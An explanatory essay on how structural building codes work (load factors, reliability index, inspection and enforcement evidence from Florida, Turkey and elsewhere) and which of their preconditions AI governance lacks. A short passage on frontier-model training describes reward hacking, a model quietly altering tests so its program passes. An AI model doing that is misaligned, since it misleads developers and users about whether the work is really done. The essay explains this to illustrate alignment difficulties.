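# Why engineering codes work for physical structures and which of their preconditions AI lacks

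## What a structural code is and what an AI code would have to do

A structural code is a set of legally adopted rules that sets the minimum strength and safety of buildings and other structures. It covers the loads a structure has to carry (its own weight, people, furniture, wind, snow) and the methods engineers must use to show that it can carry them. Collapses are rare where governments enforce these rules. In *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the engineer Bruce Ellingwood takes that rarity as a sign that code writers have mostly done their job well.

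Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would copy parts of this system, notably its licences for engineers. A copied part will work only if the conditions it depends on also exist in AI. Identifying those conditions requires examining how the original system works, and American practice is a convenient example because its rules are public.

### Model code, standard, law and licence

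Americans use the singular phrase "the building code" for several documents by different authors. A licence is separate from these documents.

The International Building Code (IBC) is a model code, a complete text that binds nobody until a government adopts it as law. *Effective Use of the International Building Code*, by the International Code Council (ICC), explains the code chapter by chapter. The code covers structural strength, fire resistance, exits, ventilation and access for disabled people. The ICC publishes the code but cannot enforce it, because a notice in its *2006 International Building Code* (2006) reserves that power to the governmental body that enacts the code.

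For much of the engineering, the IBC refers to technical standards that other bodies write. The loads come from the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures* (ASCE 7). It covers loads from dead weight to tornadoes and tsunamis, and volunteer committees of producers, consumers and regulators vote on it. Engineers use the *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* from the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) for steel, and ACI 318 from the American Concrete Institute for concrete.

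These texts become law when a government adopts them. Ohio's adopting rule, the Ohio Administrative Code's *Administration* (2023), incorporates chapters 2 to 35 of the 2021 IBC "as if set out at length herein" and adds the state's own chapter on approvals and enforcement before them. Standards also become a binding part of the code, to the extent that the code refers to them. Where a standard and the code differ, the code prevails.

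The American Wood Council's *Codes Adoption Map* shows that every state has adopted at least one International Code Council (ICC) code, but states have adopted different editions. The ICC's *International Codes-Adoption by State* (2026) lists Wyoming under the 2024 International Building Code, Wisconsin under the 2021 edition and West Virginia under the 2018 edition. American Samoa still has the 1964 edition of an older model code. Codes used to be much less uniform. In *Minimum Live Loads Allowable for Use in Design of Buildings* (1924), the Commerce Department's Building Code Committee reported that floor loads for the same use commonly varied by 100 percent between cities, and sometimes by 200 or 300 percent. Ellingwood traces ASCE 7 back to that report.

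A licence is permission that a state gives to a person who has met set requirements, and the person may not do certain work without it. Ohio also calls its approval of a set of plans a "license", but that approval applies to one building, while an engineer's licence goes with the engineer from job to job.

### One floor beam, from drawing to occupancy

Take a steel beam under an upper office floor in Ohio. It spans 30 feet, the neighbouring beams run parallel to it 10 feet away on either side, and so it carries a strip of floor 10 feet wide. Suppose that the slab, the ceiling, the ducts and the beam itself weigh 60 pounds per square foot of floor. (Those figures are an invention for the example. The rules are real.)

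The structural engineer starts with the loads. Dead load, the permanent weight, follows from the materials. Live load, the weight of people and things that come and go, is harder to determine because nobody knows who will rent the floor in twenty years, so the engineer looks it up. *UFC 3-310-01* (2005), a US military design manual that reproduces the IBC's table, lists 50 pounds per square foot for offices and 80 for corridors above the first floor. Ohio's earlier structural chapter, the Ohio Administrative Code's *Structural design* (2018), adds at least 15 pounds per square foot for partition walls in offices, whether or not the drawings show any, because tenants move them. This brings the office live load to at least 65 pounds per square foot.

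The engineer then multiplies the dead load by 1.2 and the live load by 1.6. Committees chose these factors with the help of reliability statistics, and they hold part of the beam's safety margin:

1.2 × 60 + 1.6 × 65 = 176 pounds per square foot

Over a 10-foot strip, this puts 1,760 pounds on every foot of beam. The bending effect is greatest at midspan, where mechanics gives it as the load per foot times the span squared, divided by eight:

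1,760 × 30² ÷ 8 = 198,000 pound-feet

Combinations with wind, snow and earthquake get the same treatment, and the worst one governs.

The engineer next checks the beam's strength. In the usual grade of steel, a common rolled section about 16 inches deep, weighing 31 pounds per foot, has a calculated bending strength of 225,000 pound-feet, provided that the slab keeps it from buckling sideways. Under the steel specification, the engineer may count only 90 per cent of that, or 202,500 pound-feet, which is still enough. But the beam would sag about 1.09 inches under live load, and Ohio's chapter limits that sag to 1/360 of a floor member's span, here exactly one inch. The engineer therefore moves up to a section about 18 inches deep, weighing 35 pounds per foot, which would sag about 0.8 inches.

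All of this happens before anyone orders steel, which is possible only because the theory is good. Ohio's chapter explicitly requires any system of construction to rest on "rational analysis in accordance with well-established principles of mechanics". If approved analysis cannot handle a material or method, the builder has to load-test it before construction. But testing is the exception. Ellingwood explains in the NIST history that structural engineering relies on calculation more than other engineering fields do because its projects are so large and so rarely alike.

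The engineer now seals the drawings, which have to show the design loads. The seal is a stamp and signature by which one named person takes responsibility for the design. An engineer who thinks the beam is too weak can withhold the seal, and the owner then can't file the drawings until the design changes or another engineer agrees to seal them.

The owner takes the sealed drawings to the local building department, which must approve them before work begins. A plans examiner reads them and reports to the building official, who runs the department and makes the decision. Under the Ohio Administrative Code, the examiner does not have to redo the beam calculation. When a registered professional has prepared the drawings as meeting the rules on loads, stresses and strength, the department has to examine them only for conformity with the other requirements. The engineer's own office may therefore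 be the last to check the calculation.

A building official may approve a design that the code does not foresee after deciding that it is at least equivalent to the code in strength, fire resistance, durability and safety. The International Code Council's *Legal Aspects, Permits and Inspections*, an introduction to the ICC's code for existing buildings, gives the example of buildings made from shipping containers, which counted as alternate designs under the 2018 codes. In place of the missing rules, the official relies on test data and research reports from the manufacturer.

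During construction, the owner has to tell the department when each stage is ready and keep the work exposed until an inspector has seen it. Inspectors look at foundations before the concrete is poured, and at the frame once the roof deck and bracing are in place. The builder may not work past the point of the next required inspection. Structural assemblies can also need special inspections, which the International Code Council describes as often continuous or frequent. If a beam on site doesn't match the drawings, the owner can replace it or submit revised drawings. If the owner does neither, the building official can order the work to stop. Continuing despite the order is a public nuisance under Ohio law. The owner may appeal within 30 days to a board that can reverse the order.

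Under Ohio's rules, a missed deadline blocks approval of plans but lets work proceed when an inspection is late. If the department has not approved a set of plans within 30 days, the plans count as refused, and the owner can contest the refusal at a hearing. If an inspector fails to arrive within four working days, the work may proceed. The rules give the department a strong power to refuse at both stages, but at the second, using that power depends on having enough inspectors.

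Nobody may use the finished building until the building official issues a certificate of occupancy, which also states the conditions of use. The Ohio Administrative Code requires the owner to post a commercial floor's design live load on a durable sign if it exceeds 50 pounds per square foot. LBCC's *Scope, Administration and Definitions*, a college textbook chapter, summarises the 2012 IBC's version of these rules, under which overloading a floor is unlawful and the official can revoke a certificate issued in error.

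The code keeps changing after the beam is approved, because structures elsewhere fail. Ellingwood lists investigations that exposed deficiencies in safety provisions, including those after the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, the collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena roof under snow and freezing rain in 1978, and several hurricanes and other earthquakes. A correction then has to be accepted by the committee behind the technical standard, which generally works on a five-year cycle. Next, the ICC has to take the new standard into its model code, which is on a three-year cycle. This step can be contested. ACI (2026) reported in April that its members were at a third round of hearings, arguing against opposition for the IBC to adopt the 2025 concrete standard unmodified. Each state then has to adopt the new model code. Ohio does not adopt later editions automatically, and it judges a project by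 the rules in force when the owner first applied. An existing building, such as the office with this beam, may generally stay in use unchanged long after engineers have learned to design a better beam, unless there is fraud, an outstanding order or a serious hazard.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers first train the network on enormous quantities of text, and usually code and images. Software has the network predict the next fragment of this data, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of predictions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly and has gained much of the knowledge and skill that good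 prediction requires.

Further training then turns this raw predictor into a product. Developers give the model examples of the answers they want and have people or other models rate its responses. They also set it tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems, and adjust its parameters to favour responses that score well. They run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do and how it behaves, and usually add filters and standing instructions before release.

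The engineer in Ohio picked a steel section with a known depth, weight and bending strength, and could have picked another. An AI developer does not assemble a model from parts of specified strength. The developer chooses the data, the training method and the scoring, but training sets the parameters, and no catalogue lists what a given group of them can be relied on to do.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. It differs from capability, since a very capable model can be badly aligned. Misalignment starts with the gap between what developers intend and what they can score. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by writing a correct program or by quietly altering the tests. Training reinforces whichever behaviour earned the reward, so two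 models with identical scores can behave differently once conditions change.

### What would take each step's place

An AI code would need a counterpart for each step in the beam's path. It would need a description of the requests, users and attacks that a model will meet, in place of the load table. It would also need a substitute for the strength calculation, and someone to sign it. A reviewer would need a document to review before training, or at least before release, and an inspector would need a stage at which the work can still be seen. Some authority would decide when the public may use the model. After a failure at one company, someone would have to change the rules for the rest.

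These steps depend on seven preconditions. A legislature can create some of them more or less by decree, as Ohio did with its certified building departments. Others have to exist before a code is worth writing, and a few may develop alongside it.

- A definition of failure. The first beam failed at 1.09 inches because the limit was one inch. An AI code would need a specification: a statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough to check.
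- Predictive theory. The engineer knew how far a beam would sag before the beam existed. The counterpart would be a way to work out how a model will behave in conditions that nobody has tried.
- Calibrated margins. The factors 1.2, 1.6 and 0.9 put numbers on how much to allow for uncertainty, and statistics stand behind them. An AI developer would need a quantity in which to express a margin at all, and then evidence on how large to make it.
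- Valid tests. Loading a floor tells an engineer something because the floor responds to a test weight as it would to the same weight in use. Evaluations of AI models need that property too.
- Failure records. Code writers learned from Hartford because investigators could study the collapse and publish what they found.
- Inspection with power to refuse. This takes people with access to the work, the competence to judge it and the legal authority to halt it, and enough of them to arrive within four days.
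- Accountable practitioners. Ohio's examiners can leave the strength calculation alone because an identifiable engineer answers for it. For AI, the law would have to settle who that person is and what a signature on a model would vouch for.

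## How well structural codes work, and where they fail

The rarity of collapses is weak evidence for codes on its own, because materials have improved, owners have grown richer, and most buildings never go through a storm or earthquake that would test them. Better evidence, much of it from Florida, comes from comparing buildings built before a code with those built after it, when both went through the same event.

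### Florida after Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew hit south Florida in 1992 and destroyed 25,000 homes. The state then had a patchwork of local codes, and *Building for disaster* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2021) says that construction practices and enforcement had been getting worse for twenty years. Florida replaced the patchwork with a single statewide code, fully in force from 2002. It required stronger connections between roof and walls, thicker roof decking and, in some areas, windows and doors that resist flying debris.

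In *Economic effectiveness of implementing a statewide building code* (2018), the same three researchers analysed insurance payments from 2001 to 2010 and found that the code had cut windstorm losses by up to 72 per cent. Homes that met the code suffered 53 per cent less damage and their owners were less likely to file a claim; the 72 per cent combines both effects. The 2017 working paper drew on 593,663 claims worth more than $8 billion, from about an eighth of Florida's homes, and on wind records for 18 tropical cyclones, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*.

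Whether the code was worth its cost is less settled. The published paper reports $6 of avoided loss for each $1 of added building cost, and a payback period of about eight years. The working paper reported $2.37 for each $1, projected over fifty years. Verisk's *Florida's investment in building codes pays off*, from the firm that collects much of the insurance data, reports a ratio of four to one and a payback period of twelve years. In their own summary, Czajkowski and colleagues give a range of 2.67 to 7.93, depending on which sample of losses they use. All of these estimates put the benefits above the costs, but they vary too much to rely on any single ratio. The fifty-year projection also assumes that future winds will resemble those of 2001 to 2010, a decade in which seven hurricanes struck Florida within two years. *Building code economic performance under variable wind risk* (2019)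 reports one exception to the favourable result, a more expensive option for protecting windows and doors from impact.

The 72 per cent figure has a weakness too. It comes from sorting homes by year of construction, so it can also reflect anything else that varies with a home's age, such as the condition of its roof. Newness can't be the whole explanation, because the homes that were new when Andrew arrived were built while standards were declining. Done, Simmons and Czajkowski (2018), in *Relationship between Residential Losses and Hurricane Winds*, narrowed the comparison to homes from the decade before the code and allowed for the wind's speed, duration and changes in direction. The newer homes still had significantly lower losses.

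Hurricane Irma in 2017 allowed a much tighter comparison. Wolf and Takeuchi, in *Are Building Codes an Effective Adaptation to Wind Risk?*, counted a home as damaged if satellite or drone images showed a blue tarp covering its roof, or if its owner obtained a roofing permit within a year of the storm. They then used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a jump in damage between homes from just before a rule took effect and homes from just after. Such homes are nearly the same age, so the rule should be the main difference between them. According to Kobe University's *Image analysis of blue-tarped rooftops underscores the effectiveness of stronger building codes* (2026), which summarises the results for more than a million homes in eight counties, homes under the new code were about 22 per cent less likely to suffer wind damage, and the damage that did occur was about 27 per cent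 less severe.

Simply comparing the study's raw damage rates would overstate the code's effect. In the counties that had used the older Standard Building Code, Irma damaged 6.8 per cent of homes built from 1999 to 2001 and 4.0 per cent of those built from 2002 to 2005. The rate for the newer homes was 41 per cent lower, nearly twice the 22 per cent reduction that Wolf and Takeuchi attribute to the code.

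The gap between 22 and 72 per cent has other causes. One is that tarps indicate roof damage, while insurance payments measure its cost. Another is that Florida's builders had begun to improve before 2002. After Hurricane Charley in 2004, insurers' researchers found that homes built after 1996 had 60 per cent fewer claims than older ones. Newer homes therefore show less improvement over a home built in 2001 than over one built in 1985. The 22 per cent figure is the better estimate of what the 2001 rules added, and the 72 per cent figure is closer to an upper limit on the effect of everything that changed after Andrew. In the counties that had used the Standard Building Code, Wolf and Takeuchi find that the 2004 edition lowered the share of damaged homes by about another 1.6 percentage points. They find no clear effect from the 2007 and 2010 editions.

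Most of this damage was to roofs, but the main purpose of a structural code is to keep the building standing. Hurricane Ian tested that in 2022, with gusts of 150 to 160 miles per hour. These were just below the wind speed that the current code requires designers to plan for, according to *Building Performance in Southwest Florida During Hurricane Ian*, by the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS), the insurance industry's research body. *Observations Of Building Performance in Southwest Florida During Hurricane Ian (2022)*, by IBHS researchers Giammanco, Newby and colleagues (2023), used aerial and street-level images to assess 3,646 single-family homes. It found no structural wind damage in any of the 455 that followed the modern code. It found such damage in one of 45 modern commercial buildings and in none of 57 apartment buildings and townhouses.

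Zero out of 455 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7 per cent, and photographs can miss a cracked joint. The researchers also left out areas where the sea had wrecked buildings. Even so, this is a very good result for winds so close to the design speed. It doesn't show what would happen in stronger winds. Ian was still expensive, because it stripped roof coverings, siding and soffits from modern homes too.

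California's wildfire rules show a similar effect. NBER's *The Effects of Mandatory Investment in Wildfire Resilience* reports that a house built in 2008 or later is about 40 per cent less likely to burn down than a 1990 house with the same exposure. Baylis and Boomhower (2026), in *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, compare houses across both construction years and jurisdictions, which makes a general improvement in house-building a less likely explanation for the difference.

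### The same code with better and worse enforcement

A rule about roof connections doesn't protect a house if the builder leaves the connectors out. The International Code Council's *The Florida Building Code Story* puts the insured losses from poor enforcement in Miami-Dade County during Hurricane Andrew at $4 billion, though the council sells codes and so has an interest in the subject.

To separate the effect of enforcement from that of the code's text, researchers need a measure of enforcement, and insurers have one. ISO, a subsidiary of Verisk, grades local building departments from 1 (best) to 10 on the strength of their codes and how well they enforce them. *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2017) matched these grades with windstorm losses by ZIP code. The statewide code again reduced losses by about 72 per cent, and good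 local implementation reduced them by a further 15 to 25 per cent.

That probably understates the value of enforcement. Verisk explains that the researchers counted grades 1 to 4 as favourable and everything else as unfavourable, and that most places fell between 2 and 6. They were therefore comparing good departments with middling ones, all under a binding state code. Few places in Florida, if any, went without inspections in those years. The grades also don't isolate enforcement, because each one combines its quality with the strength of the local code.

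In 2010, magnitude 7 earthquakes struck both Haiti and New Zealand. Nobody died in New Zealand, while estimates of the deaths in Haiti range from under 85,000 to 300,000. *Corruption kills* (Ambraseys and Bilham, 2011) starts from this contrast and examines how much of the world's earthquake toll is associated with corruption. Because poor countries tend to be more corrupt, the paper compares each country's perceived corruption with the level expected for its income per head. About 83 per cent of deaths from building collapse in earthquakes between 1980 and 2010 occurred in countries that were perceived as more corrupt than expected.

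The mechanism they propose is convincing. Each stage of construction hides the one before it, so a builder can leave out steel, pour concrete over the gap and bribe the inspector. Ohio's rule that work must stay exposed until an inspector has seen it is meant to prevent such concealment. The 83 per cent figure is harder to interpret. It is a share of deaths, and it would be more informative alongside the share of people at risk from earthquakes who live in those countries. A few disasters dominate the total. Corruption scores begin in 1995, so the researchers assumed that earlier levels were similar, and they acknowledge that their correlation cannot fully separate corruption from poverty.

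Turkey is a better test of enforcement because it had a good code. *Review of Seismic Risk Mitigation Policies in Earthquake-Prone Countries* dates the country's first modern seismic code to 1998, and a 2001 law introduced private inspection firms. When earthquakes struck southern Turkey in February 2023, 52 per cent of homes in the affected provinces had been built after 2001, according to *Revealing risk preferences* (2024). The earthquakes damaged or destroyed more than 230,000 buildings.

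That total combines old and new buildings, and the newer ones probably did better overall. But *A brief overview of Turkiye Earthquake* (2023) cites a reconnaissance team that found significant damage or complete collapse, which the code was meant to prevent, in over 1,000 buildings built after 2000. Some had been marketed as meeting the highest earthquake standards. Ground conditions explain part of this damage, because soft soil amplifies shaking.

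Inspection accounts for another part. *Building governance reform without accountability transfer invites urban disaster* reports that under the 2001 law, contractors in practice chose the inspection firms and building owners paid them, so a strict firm could expect to lose business. Some engineers rented out their credentials and never visited the site. A ministry audit documented the lack of oversight in 2011, but the ministry did not act on it. The government did not begin assigning firms by lottery until 2019.

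Turkey's parliament also passed construction amnesties, which in effect forgave code violations soon after a project was finished, as the Baker Institute's *Lessons From the 2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquake* explains. Duvar English's *2019 video of Erdoğan praising zoning amnesty in quake-hit province goes viral* quotes the president telling a rally in Kahramanmaraş that the government had solved the problems of 144,556 of its citizens this way. Four years later the province was in the disaster zone. An amnesty removes the penalty that might have made the owner strengthen a building, and it gives later builders reason to expect that penalties are negotiable. These sources don't give the number of forgiven buildings that fell.

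Iran had an even odder result in 2017, when a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck Kermanshah province. *Earthquake in Western Iran* reports that although most buildings in the area were old, more than 70 per cent of those destroyed had been built or renovated under mandatory codes within the previous five years. If the figure is right, builders there ignored the code so thoroughly that newer buildings were no safer than old ones.

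### Observed collapses and calculated failures

Buildings very rarely collapse outside disasters. Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the collapse frequency and failure probability of buildings*, estimate that 3.3 per million buildings collapse each year worldwide, excluding collapses from earthquakes and floods. With roughly 1.3 billion buildings in the world, that comes to about 4,300 collapses a year. The frequency varies a good deal between countries and is high in several developing ones.

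Engineers can also use statistics on loads and material strength to calculate how likely a structure is to fail. Proske and Schmid gathered 21 publications with such calculations. Excluding earthquakes and other extreme events, the median calculated probability of failure was 10.6 in a million per year, about three times the observed frequency.

Structural engineers usually warn of the opposite error. Ellingwood has argued that ignoring human mistakes is likely to make structures look safer than they are, and Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023) repeat the point in their review, *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*. On that view, real failures should outnumber calculated ones, because the formulas leave out human mistakes.

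Much of the disagreement between calculated failure rates and observed collapse rates comes from counting different things. In the calculations, "failure" means that the load on one part of a structure exceeds that part's resistance in one particular way, such as in bending. A collapse means that all or part of a building comes down. An overloaded beam may crack or sag while its neighbours take up the load, so calculated failures should outnumber collapses even if every formula is perfect. Collapse counts also include only documented cases, which lowers the observed frequency.

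The samples don't match either. Proske and Schmid stress that the 21 publications are not representative of the world's buildings. Three of the publications model human error, and the results range from 1 in 10 a year to 1 in 10 billion billion. With such a wide spread, choosing a different 21 could easily change the median by a factor of three. For bridges, dams and retaining walls, where calculation and observation are easier to match, the two differ by a factor of about two.

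The comparison is even less reliable when earthquakes and floods are included. The median calculated probability rises to 600 per million a year. Proske and Schmid estimate that these disasters multiply the observed frequency by 3 to 20, which would give about 10 to 66 per million. The paper gives the upper end as 700, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point, since its table of houses destroyed by earthquakes never exceeds 88 per million in any year. If 66 is right, the calculations look more pessimistic than the paper concludes.

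### The mistakes that the calculations leave out

Investigators of collapses usually find that someone made a mistake, and seldom that an unusually heavy load met an unusually weak beam. *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability*, a 1987 review, attributed most structural failures to errors in planning, design, construction and use. Ren and colleagues, who collected 216 publications on the subject, report that many studies attribute 60 to 90 per cent of failures to human error.

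They criticize that number. Investigations often stop at "human error", a label that can cover both a slip in arithmetic and a budget that left no money for checking the design. Readers can learn from it who made the mistake, but little about why nobody caught it.

Human error can also account for a high percentage of failures when the calculations are sound. If safety margins prevented every failure from chance variation in loads and materials, human error would cause 100 per cent of the failures that remained. If errors cause 60 to 90 per cent of the worldwide 3.3 collapses per million, they account for roughly 2 to 3 of them, and everything else accounts for 0.3 to 1.3. The median calculation of 10.6 is then 8 to 32 times too high for the causes it is supposed to cover. The surveys and the world count cover different buildings, so the exact multiple means little. But the estimate does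 show how Ellingwood's warning and the worldwide figures can both hold, because the calculations overstate the dangers they include and leave out human error, which causes most collapses.

A larger safety factor helps with mistakes only up to a point. If an engineer underestimates a load by a tenth, the spare strength will probably absorb the error. If a contractor leaves out the reinforcement, or the engineer never considers the way the structure eventually fails, no ordinary safety factor will save the building. A larger factor also doesn't make mistakes less frequent. Ren and colleagues quote an earlier researcher, Allen, who called safety factors "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". Reducing mistakes is the job of checkers, inspectors and the engineer whose licence is at stake.

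An explanation of why structural codes work therefore has to cover both design and checking. Engineers can choose a safety margin before a building exists, and ordinary loads almost never use it up. Other people then find enough of the mistakes before anyone moves in. Turkey wrote modern margins into its code but undermined the checking by letting contractors choose their inspectors. Checking also depends on the margin, because an inspector can't tell that half the steel is missing unless the design specifies how much there should be.

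## How physics and statistics set a safety margin

Engineers determine how much steel a design needs by comparing two quantities. The load effect, Q, is what the loads do to one part of the structure, such as the bending they cause in a beam. The resistance, R, is the greatest load effect the part can carry before it fails in a defined way. The part fails if Q exceeds R.

Theodore Galambos's *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981) defines failure as the point where the part stops being usable, whether because it buckles, breaks, sags too far or vibrates too much. Engineers call each of these a limit state and compare Q with R separately for each one.

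Nobody knows Q or R exactly before the building exists. The steel may be weaker than labeled, the tenants may bring in more filing cabinets than the designers expected, and the theory used to calculate bending from load is always slightly wrong. The safety margin has to cover all three errors together.

### One factor for everything

Until the 1960s, American codes set the safety margin with a single number. The engineer calculated the stress under the expected loads and kept it below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the material yields, or starts to deform permanently. A limit of 60 per cent of the yield stress, for instance, gives a safety factor of 5/3. Code writers chose these fractions using judgement based on experience. In his history for NIST, Ellingwood says that no one knew what risk of failure such a factor implied.

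The risk also differed between structures with the same factor. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) explains why in Special Publication 577 (1980), the study behind the 1.2 and 1.6 in the Ohio example. Two concrete roofs can have the same design snow load and allowable stress even if one is a heavy slab on beams and the other a thin folded plate. Engineers can predict the weight of concrete far better than the weight of snow. Most of the heavy roof's load is its own weight, so its total load is less uncertain and it is less likely to fail than the light one.

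Loads that oppose each other are a worse problem. Suppose a tower's weight presses on its base with 400 pounds per square inch, while the design wind pulls up on one side with 500, leaving a net tension of 100. If the material can take 200, the tower appears to have a safety factor of 2. But if the wind load turns out 20 per cent higher, the pull rises to 600, the net tension doubles to 200, and no margin is left. Engineers have attributed the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this effect.

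### Separate factors for load and strength

The modern check, which the engineer in Ohio used, splits the margin and attaches each piece to one source of uncertainty:

φRₙ ≥ 1.2D + 1.6L

D and L are the effects of the code's dead and live loads. Rₙ is the nominal strength, which the engineer calculates from handbook dimensions and the specified strength of the material. The factor φ (phi), which was 0.9 for the office beam, allows for parts that turn out weaker than calculated. The dead load gets the smaller load factor because it is easier to predict.

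Where wind opposes weight, the 1980 factors multiply the weight by 0.9 and the wind by 1.3, making both less favourable to the structure. For the tower, this gives 1.3 × 500 − 0.9 × 400 = 290 pounds per square inch of tension. The material can take only 200, so the design fails the check despite its apparent safety factor of 2.

Loads also rarely peak together. According to the National Bureau of Standards, the average live load at any moment is about a quarter of the basic design value, which for an office means 12 pounds per square foot instead of 50. Ellingwood's team therefore assumed that the worst moment in a building's life comes when one load reaches its 50-year maximum and the others are at everyday levels, so their check for wind includes only half of the design live load. They acknowledge that this assumption is too optimistic where two loads can approach their peaks together.

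To choose factors like these, a committee needs a measure of how reliable a design is. The usual one is the reliability index, β (beta), which in its simplest form is

β = ln(R/Q) ÷ √(V_R² + V_Q²)

In this formula, R is the average resistance, or strength, and Q is the average load effect. V_R and V_Q are their scatter relative to the average, so a V of 0.10 means that values typically lie about 10 per cent above or below the average. The logarithm, ln, is zero when average strength equals average load and grows as strength increases relative to load. The index, β, therefore measures the distance between average strength and average load in units of their combined scatter. If average strength is twice average load, β is about 4 when the combined scatter is 0.17, but only about 2 when it is 0.34.

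The formula is practical because it uses only averages and scatter. Engineers rarely have enough data to know the full shape of a probability distribution, especially at the extremes where failures happen. Galambos gives typical values of β as 2 to 6, with each additional unit making failure very roughly ten times less likely.

### A worked example from 1981

Galambos illustrates the formula with a steel floor beam that runs continuously over two spans of 28 feet. The beams are 32 feet apart. The floor's dead load is 57.5 pounds per square foot and its basic live load is 50.

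The beam's nominal bending strength is the specified yield stress of the steel, 36,000 pounds per square inch, multiplied by a number for the size and shape of the cross-section. Real beams depart from this value for three reasons, and Galambos had statistics on each. The theory is imperfect: in 41 tests of such beams, the measured strength averaged 1.06 times the prediction, with a scatter of 7 per cent. The steel varies: its actual yield stress averaged 1.05 times the specified value, with a scatter of 10 per cent. Fabrication varies too, although the cross-sections matched the handbook on average, with a scatter of 5 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives the ratio of real to nominal strength, and the separate scatters combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

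1.06 × 1.05 × 1.00 = 1.11

V_R = √(0.07² + 0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.13

On the load side, dead loads average 1.05 times their calculated value, with a scatter of 10 per cent. For the live load, a formula lowers the basic 50 pounds per square foot to 30, because people and furniture rarely crowd so large a floor everywhere at once. The highest live load in 50 years averages about that reduced value, with a scatter of 25 per cent. Mechanics then converts the loads into bending. The dead load contributes 1,559 kip-inches (a kip is 1,000 pounds) and the live load about 774, which makes an average load effect of 2,333. The scatter of the total is

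V_Q = √((0.10 × 1,559)² + (0.25 × 774)²) ÷ 2,333 = 0.11

The steel specification of 1978 allowed two ways of designing this beam. The traditional method, which limits the stress, leads to a section weighing 62 pounds per foot. The alternative multiplies all loads by 1.7 and compares them with the full bending strength of the beam, and it leads to a section of 50 pounds per foot. Galambos puts the average strength of the heavier beam at 6,065 kip-inches, so that

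β = ln(6,065/2,333) ÷ √(0.13² + 0.11²) = 5.6

The lighter beam has a β of 3.5. Galambos's proposed factored check, with φ at 0.85, leads to the same section.

Galambos gets 6,065 by mistakenly multiplying the nominal strength by 1.17, when his own statistics and table of results both give 1.11. With 1.11, the average strengths are 5,754 and 4,036 kip-inches, and β is about 5.3 for the heavier beam and 3.2 for the lighter. The comparison between the designs still holds, but the 5 per cent error in average strength changes the lighter beam's calculated probability of failure by a factor of about three.

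So one specification allowed two beams for the same floor, about two units of β apart, and the safer one used 24 per cent more steel. By Galambos's rough rule, the lighter beam is about a hundred times more likely to fail. If the logarithms of strength and load followed bell curves exactly, the ratio would be more than ten thousand. Nobody has the data to decide between those answers, because they depend on beams far weaker and loads far heavier than almost any on record. Galambos therefore calls this kind of reliability "notional". It can be used to compare designs but not to predict how often real structures will fail.

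The simple formula also gives different values of β depending on how the failure condition is written. The National Bureau of Standards wrote the condition for one steel beam in four equivalent ways, as a difference or a ratio and in terms of strength or stress, and got 3.97, 4.28, 5.25 and 5.26. For its own work, the team used a more elaborate method, which finds the combination of conditions closest to average at which a structure fails and takes β as the distance to it. For this beam, that combination is steel about 36 per cent weaker and a cross-section about 13 per cent smaller than average, and β is 5.14 however the condition is written.

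### Copying the reliability of existing buildings

The formula for β does not determine how high β should be. Engineers had a comprehensive probability theory of structural safety by the early 1960s, and Canada issued a steel specification based on this approach in 1974. In the United States, an obstacle was coordinating the separate committees for steel, concrete and timber. If each had chosen its own load factors, an engineer putting concrete floors on a steel frame would have had to apply two sets of factors to the same loads. So Ellingwood brought Galambos, James MacGregor and C. Allin Cornell to the bureau in the summer of 1979 to work out one set for all materials.

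They began by calculating β for the kinds of parts that existing codes already produced. The results varied widely:

| Part and loading | Typical β under the codes of 1979 |
|---|---|
| Steel beam, dead and live load | 2.5 |
| Steel beam, dead load and snow | 2.9 |
| Concrete beam, dead and live load | 2.8 |
| Concrete beam, dead load and snow | 3.1 |
| Laminated timber beam, dead and live load | 2.2 to 2.6 |
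| Concrete beam in shear, minimum reinforcement | 2.0 |
| Brick wall in compression, inspected work | 7.4 |
| Same brick wall, uninspected work | 4.7 |
| Steel beam with earthquake load, Boston | 2.0 |
| Steel beam with earthquake load, Los Angeles | 1.5 |

Many of the most common parts fell between 2.5 and 3.0. The team chose 3.0 as the target for dead load combined with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was added, and 1.75 for earthquakes. They explained that engineers generally agreed that existing designs in the common cases were satisfactory, and that codes should change cautiously.

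A β of 3.0 is therefore the approximate reliability of buildings that the profession was already content with. Nobody reached it by deciding how much risk people should have to bear, or by weighing lives against the price of steel. Relying on existing buildings was sensible for ordinary loads, because every building carries its own weight every day and large numbers of them had done so for decades. It was less sensible for earthquakes, because most buildings had never been through a severe one, so the profession's satisfaction with them was weak evidence that they would survive it.

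The team knew they were copying differences they could not fully explain. They thought buildings might resist wind better than calculated, because cladding and neighbouring members share the load, but they had not shown this. They invited the profession to find this extra strength, justify the lower target, admit that designs for gravity were wasteful, or raise the wind and earthquake loads. They saw arguments for and against each option and chose none.

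The team then looked for fixed factors that would bring designs as close as possible to the targets. For each mix of loads, they calculated the strength that the target required and the strength that a trial set of factors would require. They squared the difference and weighted it by how common they thought the mix was. They then chose factors that made the total across all mixes small. The weights were their best estimates, based on little data.

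The team then adjusted the calculated factors for practical reasons. The best factor for dead load was about 1.1, but the team doubted that the profession would accept a number so low and set it at 1.2. For steel beams, the best live load factor was 2.10, with a φ of 0.96. For one common type of concrete beam, it was 1.83, with a φ of 0.87. A single live load factor for all materials had to be a compromise, and 1.6 and 1.7 both worked. The team chose 1.6 because it gave the material committees slightly more freedom in choosing φ.

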